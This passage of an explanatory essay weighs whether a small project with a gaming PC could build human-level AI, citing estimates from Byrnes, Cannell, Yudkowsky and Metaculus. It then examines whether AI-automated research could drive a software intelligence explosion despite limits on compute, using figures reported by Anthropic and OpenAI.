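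These lags are much shorter than the waits in the table because they concern running a model that someone else trained. For example, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b fits easily on an RTX 4090 because its roughly 20 billion parameters take about 10 GB at four bits each. It does far better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took about as much compute as training GPT-3.

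## Could a small project with little hardware still get there first?

A small project that uses known methods can only follow the largest developers, because better algorithms help those developers too. To reach human-level AI first, it would need a method the large developers don't have. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, thinks that such a method exists, that nobody has found it yet, and that it will need very little hardware.

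### A scientist on a gaming PC

Byrnes's estimates in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* are for an AI as good as John von Neumann at inventing new science and technology. Besides his 75% estimate for a PC with an RTX 4090, he gives an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be able to run such an AI at no less than a fifth of human speed.

He started from Carlsmith's count of the signals between neurons and lowered several of the numbers:

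1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. Carlsmith allowed for 10¹⁵, but Byrnes thinks that figure wrongly gives all neurons as many synapses as the large ones in the cortex.
2. A signal crosses each synapse 0.1 to 1 times a second, and Byrnes thinks 0.1 is the better guess. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second.
3. Each signal takes at most 1 FLOP to process, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. Byrnes points to a model of cortical neurons in which the signals do little more than simple logic, such as checking whether two inputs arrive together.
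4. The total is at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The RTX 4090 reaches 8.3 × 10¹³.

Byrnes considers this a very conservative limit. He would lower it by perhaps another factor of 100, because a program that matches the brain's function needn't simulate its neurons. He illustrates the saving with the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 MHz. Imitating it perfectly required a 3 GHz PC, a thousand times faster. But in the 1990s people played the same games on 25 MHz PCs, with programs that imitated the console less exactly.

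The example shows how wasteful exact simulation can be, but the people who wrote the more efficient programs knew what the games were supposed to do and could patch them one by one. Nobody understands the cortex that well. Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the card roughly matches the brain without it.

His greatest worry is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with far more computation. In that case, human-level AI could still need a data centre several years after it arrives. He also thinks he may have misunderstood how much memory the brain's method needs.

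### How much a brain has to store

Byrnes based his first guess, that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB, on GPT-3. He thought the model could be compressed to about 100 GB and that it knew roughly 100 times as much as any person about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on, so this kind of knowledge would take up about 1 GB in a person. He guessed that it occupies about a tenth of the cortex, which gives 10 GB for the whole cortex. As a check, he calculated that someone who permanently stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB.

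Ten gigabytes spread over 10¹⁴ synapses is less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes attributes this to synapses doing the brain's calculations as well as storing its knowledge, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex also has many small patches that must each learn separately to detect edges, whereas a computer program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

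In one of two corrections he made in June 2024, he raised his limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The text of those books might compress to about 3 GB, but Peek could also memorise phone books, which are much harder to compress.

The other correction was that Byrnes had confused how much a brain knows with how much room it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of unlikely ideas in case evidence builds up for one of them. This would explain why developers often get a better small model by training a big one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. The correction also made Byrnes worry more about memory bandwidth, because he thinks a real human-level AI has to keep learning while it works. He guessed that fewer than 1% of the brain's signals involve these unlikely ideas,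 and kept his 75% and 85% estimates.

### Yudkowsky's 286

Yudkowsky has made a much stronger claim than Byrnes. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he said he thought a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level intelligence that ran at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. The program might have less fine control of movement. His more cautious remark about a home computer from 1995 was about what human programmers might eventually achieve.

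Byrnes found no written argument for either claim. He doubts the one about the 286, which can address only 16 megabytes of memory, less than a six-hundredth of even his lower guess for a brain. Vision would be a problem too. Processing a 320 × 240 picture ten times a second leaves a 12.5 MHz chip about 16 clock cycles for each dot, barely enough for one multiplication. A clever program could skip most of the dots and follow only what moves, so this doesn't rule out the 286. Byrnes didn't pursue the question, because governments would find even an AI that ran on an RTX 4090 almost impossible to control. By his account, about 130,000 of those cards had been sold by early 2023.

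### Training it as well

A small project also has to train its AI. Byrnes puts the ratio of training to running at about 20 for a human engineer, while Karnofsky puts it at several hundred million for AI. Carl Shulman has suggested that the ratios differ so much because the brain is a very large model that gets by on very little training. By the scaling laws for language models, a network as big as the brain ought to learn for millions of years, but early humans would have died long before that. Byrnes thinks this is at most part of the answer, because he believes the brain stores much less than the explanation requires and doubts that the same scaling laws apply to it.

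By 2025 he was more definite. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that one gaming card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, though this might take many months. He expects researchers would in practice use about ten H100s, data-centre chips that can each do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and finish in a couple of weeks.

Byrnes's numbers imply that the AI would learn more efficiently than a child. A brain that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s does about 6 × 10²² FLOP in 20 years. Ten H100s at full speed would take 73 days to match that, so in two weeks they could do only about a fifth of it. He expects some of the saving to come from avoiding things that slow people down.

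He also guesses that once the new kind of AI did anything that looked like a step towards general intelligence, turning it into a superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He contrasts this estimate with the millions of person-years in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*.

The difference comes from how Byrnes thinks the two kinds of AI learn. A language model becomes useful quickly by imitating what people have written, but he expects it to struggle to go much beyond that. An AI that learned like a brain would start with nothing, as AlphaZero did when it taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Nearly all the difficulty would lie in making it useful at all. He reasons that a method able to learn that much by itself could keep improving with more training and a little more work.

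His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years therefore leaves out the work of finding the method. He says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand how the cortex learns, without success. He expects the new approach in 5 to 25 years, but doesn't claim to know.

### Cannell's objection about memory

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics chips and studied neuroscience, accepts the figure of 10¹⁴ signals a second but disagrees about what it would take to reproduce them on graphics chips. He therefore expects training to need about a thousand chips. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he puts the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes and a high-end chip's memory at 100 GB, so it would take a hundred such chips, or more than 400 RTX 4090s, just to hold that much data.

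Commenters on Byrnes's 2023 post worked through similar calculations. One assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection. By that count, 17 H100s would be fast enough to do the brain's arithmetic, but storing the connections would take 68 terabytes, the memory of about 850 H100s.

Another commenter argued that the card's advertised speed is misleading here. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying full tables of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse, so most entries in such a table would be zeros. Counting the wasted multiplications by zero, the commenter put the requirement at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁴. If the chip had to fetch about one byte per operation, it would also need to move 10¹⁴ bytes a second, a hundred times what an RTX 4090 can.

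Byrnes answers that a program need not store knowledge the way the brain does. The critics reply that a compressed model has to use all of its parameters for every answer, whereas a larger one can look up the few it needs. If they are right, compressing the brain's knowledge into 10 GB would increase the arithmetic required.

Byrnes tested this objection against GPT-3. Running the model forwards and backwards once takes roughly 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. By his figures, a thought lasting 0.3 seconds takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the tenth of the cortex that deals with language and ideas. The compact model therefore did a tenth as much arithmetic as the brain, the opposite of what the objection predicts. But it is hard to say whether one GPT-3 token is equivalent to one human thought. His critic also pointed out that GPT-3 needed vastly more text than any person hears or reads, and thought the brain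 uses its extra connections to learn from less.

The dispute matters a lot for an individual with a gaming PC but less for a funded start-up, which could rent a thousand chips for a few weeks. Training would be a bigger obstacle if Cannell is right that human-level AI will take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Ten H100s would need about three years for the lower figure and about 300 years for the higher one.

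### What forecasters expected

In *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2019) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how much computing power it would take to match a human mind five years after the first system did so. A system qualified if it worked at about human speed and was an emulated brain, an AI that passes a demanding Turing test, or a computer that otherwise equals human intelligence. When Byrnes checked in January 2023, the median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 3,000 times Byrnes's own figure.

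A later copy of the forecasts, titled *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?*, shows little agreement among the forecasters, who by then numbered 122.

| Forecast | FLOP/s | Equivalent in RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 6.8 × 10¹⁴ | 8 |
| Median | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1,900 |
| Upper quartile | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 520,000 |

A quarter of the forecast probability lay at or below the speed of eight gaming cards, which a small project could easily buy. In the comments, Byrnes found only one detailed argument for the high numbers, from Aguirre, who expected the brain's computing efficiency to be within a factor of a few hundred of the physical limit. Byrnes thought Aguirre had no real basis for this, since much of the brain's energy goes on moving signals along nerve fibres, which involves no computation.

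Byrnes later noticed that the question also requires a less capable system than the kind he has in mind. A huge language model might pass the Turing test by brute force without being able to do von Neumann's work, so the forecasters could be right about the first system to pass even if Byrnes is right about his kind.

### Why nobody has found it yet

Large companies spend billions of dollars looking for better AI, so it would be surprising if they had overlooked a method thousands of times cheaper than their own. Byrnes associates this argument with Paul Christiano, and concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear long after somebody could have invented them. His few counterexamples include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical problem with a $1 million prize. Its proof could turn out to be short, even though people have wanted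 one for a very long time.

The cortex shows that at least one powerful learning method exists that nobody can yet write down. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what its layers do, but none has led to a program that does anything impressive. The cortex is therefore better evidence of an overlooked idea in AI than suitcase wheels are, because no large industry was racing to invent the wheels.

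Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from the brain. He thinks that over hundreds of millions of years, evolution repeatedly arrived at similar brain designs in unrelated animals, and that AI researchers have now arrived at them too with neural networks. A far better method would have to be one that both evolution and researchers had missed. He adds that programmers have usually needed only a few years to get the most out of a new generation of hardware, and gives the video-game programmer John Carmack as an example.

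Christiano argues that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one and will already change the world a great deal. Yudkowsky quotes this claim in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about Christiano's essay on "takeoff speeds". If so, a small project would have little chance of surprising everyone, because others would see the weaker version and invest in it.

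Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a weaker version, but not that it would have much effect. He asked where he could find the earlier paper with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also returned to his example of chimpanzees, which he thought had at least 95% of our brain's design but far less than a tenth of our impact. Christiano replied that evolution had not been trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas companies will try to make every version of an AI useful. That seems a fair point about companies that already have a working product, but it is less convincing for a method that does nothing useful until it is nearly complete, which is what Byrnes expects.

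In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), the sequel to this exchange, Yudkowsky offered EfficientZero as a recent example of a sudden jump. The program had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, in an area where DeepMind had been working hard. He thought this might refute Christiano's view as applied to modern AI, but admitted he was having trouble finding out how many frames DeepMind's own program, MuZero, would have needed. The example also concerns how much experience a program needs, not how much computation.

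### Whether a large cluster would get there first

Even if Byrnes is right about the final method, a large company might be the first to use it. The first commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects researchers to find an inefficient version before the efficient one. If that version needed a thousand times as much computation as a human childhood, nobody could train it on a gaming card. It would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Byrnes's figures, roughly three times what OpenAI used for GPT-4 and an eighth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Several companies could pay for that immediately. The commenter thinks somebody with a big cluster would automate much of AI research this way more than a year before a superintelligence could be trained on one card.

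The commenter also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. Computer programs took many years to go from good amateur to champion level at chess or Go. The commenter estimates that AlphaGo Zero, a related program, needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled play to far beyond the best human. By that estimate, a project that had trained a skilled AI on ten H100s would need 300 to 3,000 of them to make the same advance in the same time.

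In 2023 Byrnes argued that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on big ones, so a start-up or a university group could easily be the first to find a method that scales differently. They might then improve it with the machines they had instead of preparing it for a giant data centre. In 2025 he added that progress would be gradual only if something slowed it down, and he couldn't think of anything that would. He expects anyone who gets stuck to find the missing tricks in the 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already written.

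The commenter suggests that an inefficient method might slowly be made efficient, which has taken years with language models. This seems more likely if the early version shows clear promise, because it would then attract funding quickly. A small project would have its best chance if the early version looked useless to everyone else.

### Paying for the search

The cost of experiments could also put the discovery out of a small project's reach. At $2 an hour to rent each H100, the 73-day run described above would cost about $35,000. If that were 9.6% of the project's total spending, the same share as at OpenAI in 2024, the total would be about $365,000, which a start-up could still afford.

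But OpenAI knew roughly what it was building. A team looking for an unknown method might need many more attempts, and a thousand failed full-length runs at this price would cost $35 million. Small trials would be much cheaper, but they only help if a method's advantage is visible at small scale. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with the size of the run, so a team with little hardware could have underrated it.

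### DeepSeek

In January 2025, many people took the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small project could match the leaders cheaply. The technical report on its V3 model gives a cost of $5.6 million, which is the price of renting 2,048 H800 chips (a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market) for the 2.8 million chip-hours of final training. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

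DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of what GPT-4's took. An RTX 4090 would need some 1,300 years to do that much computation. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It later put the cost of that stage, which required V3 as a starting point, at $294,000.

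The company's total hardware is less certain. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Even if those figures are several times too high, DeepSeek was not a small project. The V3 report lists well over a hundred contributors. DeepSeek did show that a skilled team with much less hardware than OpenAI could match a known kind of model within a year or two.

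### Tiny recursive models

Some recent work comes from very small projects. In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with only 27 million parameters. It goes over a problem repeatedly and improves its answer each time. The company tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and has to work out the rule.

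ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, found that the small model scored 32% on the first version of the puzzles and 2% on the harder second version. DeepSeek's R1, with about 25,000 times as many parameters, had scored about 16% on the first. ARC Prize then tested what contributed to the small model's performance. An ordinary Transformer of the same size did nearly as well, so the "hierarchical" design that gave the model its name mattered little. Most of the benefit came from having the model repeatedly improve its answers and from training it on altered copies of the puzzles.

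The model also trained on the example grids from the puzzles it would have to solve. When ARC Prize trained it on those grids alone, it kept about three quarters of its score on the public set, which suggests it had mostly learned those particular puzzles rather than a general skill.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal, simplified the idea a few months later. Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and scored 40% on the first version of ARC Prize's benchmark and 6% on the second, as measured by ARC Prize. Training takes about three days on four H100s, which costs less than $600 at $2 an hour per GPU, so one person with a modest budget was able to make an advance on a problem that large companies cared about.

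The large models soon moved ahead. In February 2026 ARC Prize measured 96% and 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which can also write, program and answer questions about science. The tiny model can't do any of that. Its performance is good evidence that small networks can beat big ones at a narrow task they have trained for, but people already knew this from chess. The tiny model would support Byrnes much more strongly if it could also learn an unrelated subject by itself.

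### Small laboratories

Keen Technologies comes closest to the project people imagined in the 2000s. Carmack, the video-game programmer, started the company in 2022 with $20 million. He has said that the program for a general AI may be only tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write. Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", joined him in 2023. In 2025 Carmack showed a system that learns to play games on a real Atari console by watching the screen through a camera and moving the joystick with a motor. That is still a long way from human-level AI, but the handful of researchers there are working on how a machine can learn quickly from its own experience, which is close to what Byrnes thinks is missing.

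Safe Superintelligence has a small team but a lot of money. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people behind AlexNet, co-founded it in June 2024. By April 2025 it had about 20 employees and had raised $3 billion. A third of that could rent about 57,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each.

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet had needed two graphics chips and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper had used more than 64. He concluded that testing a new idea takes some computing power but not the largest cluster in the world. He also argued that his company's position was better than it looked, because its bigger rivals use much of their hardware to serve customers.

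Other well-known researchers have raised similar amounts. Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, left Meta and started AMI Labs to try a different approach, and the company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Investors are evidently willing to bet on a few people with a new idea, but these founders have asked for far more than the price of a few computers. If they shared Byrnes's view of the hardware needed, they could have tested their ideas with a thousandth of the money.

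## If AI systems do the research, does hardware still limit progress?

Small laboratories still have to hire people who can find new ideas, but a developer whose AI could do research would run AI researchers on its chips instead. If those AI researchers found better algorithms, the same chips could run more AI researchers.

Yudkowsky once expected a basement project to improve itself this way. People who discuss the idea now mostly picture a large laboratory and ask how far it could get by improving only its software, before anyone could supply more chips. They call the fast version of this a software intelligence explosion. AI has already made small improvements to software of this kind. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithms that cut language models' training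 time by 1%.

### When the loop speeds up

Tom Davidson, who added AI-run research to Cotra's forecast in 2023, returned to the question with Daniel Eth in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 study for the research organisation Forethought. Their argument depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

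Suppose AI systems doing research double the efficiency of their own software. The same chips can now run twice as many of these systems, but the easiest improvements are gone, so the next doubling takes more work. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty and each doubling comes sooner than the last, while if *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

The quantity *r* is close to Yudkowsky's *k*, but people can try to measure *r*. When progress is steady, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If both triple every year, *r* is 1.

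The table assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, the number of chips stays fixed, and twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work in a day. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times more efficient.

| *r* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5,800 years | 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
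| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 3.6 | 2 days | 15 months |

Eth and Davidson argued that *r* could plausibly be above 1. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, then used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They also allowed for AI researchers duplicating each other's work and for a limit to how efficient software can get. They guessed there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

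The range for *r* allows for both an explosion and near-stagnation, so these percentages are mostly judgement. The historical evidence also comes from software that people wrote, and AI systems that do research may be good at different things.

Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists point out that progress could still fade if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

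### When experiments run short

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. A laboratory with a thousand times more researchers and no extra chips might end up with a very long queue for its computers. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula from economics to describe how much this would matter:

*F* = (*γ* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

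- ***F*** is research output, the combined effect of labour and experiments.
- ***K*** is the compute available for experiments.
- ***L*** is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- ***γ*** is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. Labour gets the rest.
- ***σ*** is the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily labour can replace compute. If *σ* is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use 2% more compute per researcher.

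When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*).

Labour and compute have equal weights and both start at 1. Labour then increases 1,000-fold while compute stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1, and research output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or almost exactly 2. The other rows use the same formula.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
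|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the first ten-fold increase in labour provides most of the benefit, and the next hundred-fold increase adds very little.

The elasticity also changes how large *r* has to be. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that *r* exceeds 1. If it is exactly 1, labour accounts for only half the effect in this example, so *r* has to exceed 2. If it is below 1, research output has a ceiling, and an explosion is possible only if each improvement makes the next so much easier to find that a fixed group of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

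A ceiling can still leave room for a large one-off gain. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 1/*γ*, where *γ* is the weight of compute, so if that weight were a tenth, unlimited labour would raise output ten-fold. If a company spends its money efficiently, compute's share of its budget gives the weight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' pay. If the rest counts as compute, its weight is about two-thirds, and unlimited labour would raise output to only about 1.5 times its current level.

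### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper over that period while researchers' pay rose. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably easy to substitute for each other.

On this basis they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. By the formula above, a thousand times more labour would then raise research output about 330-fold, and a shortage of chips would not be a major obstacle.

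They also tried a second version, because an experiment that was informative in 2016 may say little about a model trained with thousands of times more compute. This version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models:

*E* = *x* × research compute / training compute

The factor *x* accounts for learning from smaller runs. If a company can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth of the full size, *x* is 1,000. The estimated elasticity in this version was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

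The two versions differ on whether experiments got cheaper or more expensive. If the price of a FLOP falls ten-fold while the largest training runs grow 100-fold, an experiment of fixed size costs a tenth as much, but one at the scale of the largest models costs ten times as much. In both versions the companies moved their spending from people towards compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they were buying more of it because the price had fallen. If full-size experiments were getting more expensive faster than researchers were, the companies shifted their spending despite the rising price, which suggests that they couldn't do without those experiments.

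The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and most of the variation comes from companies training bigger models over time. The staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did.

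Wu's later work with Denain makes that assumption less plausible. They put final training runs at less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in the same year, so experiments would have used several times as much compute as training, rather than a third as much. The two sources may define training differently. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimated elasticity if the true ratio had stayed constant. Denain and Wu found broadly similar ratios at two Chinese companies, but their figures don't show how the ratio changed over time.

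The first estimate also depends on the data and method used. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute another way. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. An elasticity of 0.89 would still allow a lot of progress. A thousand times more labour would raise output about 16-fold, and no amount of labour could raise it more than about 325-fold. Whether the elasticity is slightly above or below 1 determines what happens in the very long run, but matters much less over the first few years.

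### Smaller experiments and better ones

People who expect rapid progress reply that AI systems doing research would use their chips more efficiently than human researchers do. The systems could think longer before each experiment, stop failing runs early and try ideas on small models first.

A company that already learns from runs a thousandth of the full size gets no further benefit from that ability as its models grow. In the second version of the formula, a fixed *x* changes neither the estimated elasticity nor the conditions for an explosion. For small tests to provide further benefit, AI researchers would have to predict the results of large runs from ever smaller ones. That is hard if a method's advantage grows with the size of the run, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer.

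The gains from choosing experiments better are also limited. If one in 20 of a laboratory's experiments yields useful information, perfect judgement about which to run would make its chips 20 times more productive. Further gains would require more chips, smaller experiments or better ideas.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model quickly, offers a test in which experiments are cheap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a comparison of AI agents and human contributors that METR published in July 2026. METR interviewed contributors and estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements for less, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham compares this to picking apples, with the agents quickly clearing the low branches but unable to reach the rest.

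The agents' curve comes from a single run, and newer models may do better. But the agents' spending covered experiments as well as running the AI, so a shortage of chips can't explain why they stopped. They seem to have run out of ideas that worked, so more of the same labour may achieve little even where compute is plentiful.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose latest version appeared in September 2026, tries to calculate whether the loop already sustains itself. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of a scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built in 2025 by combining test results.

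1. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, according to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, and research inputs have also roughly tripled. This makes *r* about 1.
2. Multiplying a model's training compute by *e* (about 2.7) raises its score by about 6.5 points. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms should have the same effect as doubling compute, and add about 4.5 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research output. That works out at roughly 15% per point.

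Nobody has measured how much AI raises research productivity per point, so Cunningham and his co-authors made a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its staff said AI made them about four times more productive. If AI made no difference when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, productivity rose 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required research to become about 12 times more productive over the same 16 points.

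They think four-fold is very likely an overestimate. METR's own survey of technical workers, also based on self-reports, found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. A two-fold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Total research output also rises by less than researchers' productivity, because people are only one input.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is that efficiency improves ten-fold a year. Using that instead of three-fold in the first step raises *r* to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% that Anthropic's survey implies. But if research inputs have recently grown faster than three-fold a year, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation gives no good evidence that the loop was sustaining itself in 2026, but it doesn't rule that out. The economists also expect the benefit of each extra point to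 keep rising.

Even a loop above the threshold could stop early. Suppose two necessary parts of a training run each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times more efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times more efficient, and no further improvement to it can bring the total gain above two-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore considers "growth spurts" likely, in which progress is rapid until it is limited by whatever AI can't yet speed up.

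The first bursts of rapid progress would probably come in work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster. Software could become much more efficient without AI getting better at judging which big idea to pursue, or at jobs outside computing.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* studies a related limit: research consists of many tasks that all have to get done, and only people can do some of them. Greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more AI workers on the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that still need a person. The paper deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so even if it shows that AI can replace human researchers, a lack of chips could still hold up the laboratory's work.

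### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Outsiders know little about how much AI research AI already does. Public tests measure what models can do, but Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that they can't show how much the models speed up AI development. The available figures come from companies with a commercial interest in how capable their models look.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely by itself). Claude leads a task, which is AL4, if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was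 at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic produced the figures from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own AI to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI work, and that companies have no standard method to follow.

The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. The gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to supervise and check it. As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, people's capacity to review it became the limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

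Some of Anthropic's other figures come closer to measuring output. The code each engineer adds to its software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though progress may not have risen as much. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in research with those of its human researchers. In April 2026 its best model made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. This comparison is more relevant to the dispute about compute, because a laboratory that makes better decisions wastes fewer experiments.

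OpenAI has published figures for how much AI its researchers use. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't give the share itself, so the starting point may have been tiny. A chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

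These numbers show that OpenAI is willing to give up a growing amount of compute for AI labour, presumably because it finds the labour useful, but they don't measure how much faster its research is going. They also reflect a choice that the simple formula leaves out, since chips that run AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time.

The same distinction between automation and speed applies to forecasts. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 METR study, forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute, the combined effect of more chips and better algorithms, would grow three times faster by 2029. The median expert put it at 20% and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, at 8%. Clark could be right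 about automation even if progress doesn't become three times faster.

### Few chips against many

Automated research would make chips more important to a small project. In 2012, three talented people with two graphics cards could compete with anyone, because a large company couldn't hire a thousand times more talent. If AI did the research, a project with a thousand times more chips would also have a thousand times more AI researchers of the same quality.

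In Whitfill and Wu's formula, a project with 1,000 times as much labour and compute as another produces 1,000 times as much research output, however easily labour and compute can replace each other. Suppose both projects start with the same AI and the larger one doubles the AI's efficiency in six months. The smaller one would need 500 years to do the same, or about 16 years if researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that progress grows only with the square root of research output. A small project could download an open-weight model able to do research, but it would have few chips to run it on. At $2 an hour for an H100, the $600 a day that the median OpenAI researcher spends on AI would rent about 12 of them around the clock.

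Better AI can also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, which in turn help produce still better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this as a second feedback loop that could make progress accelerate even if software improvements alone couldn't.

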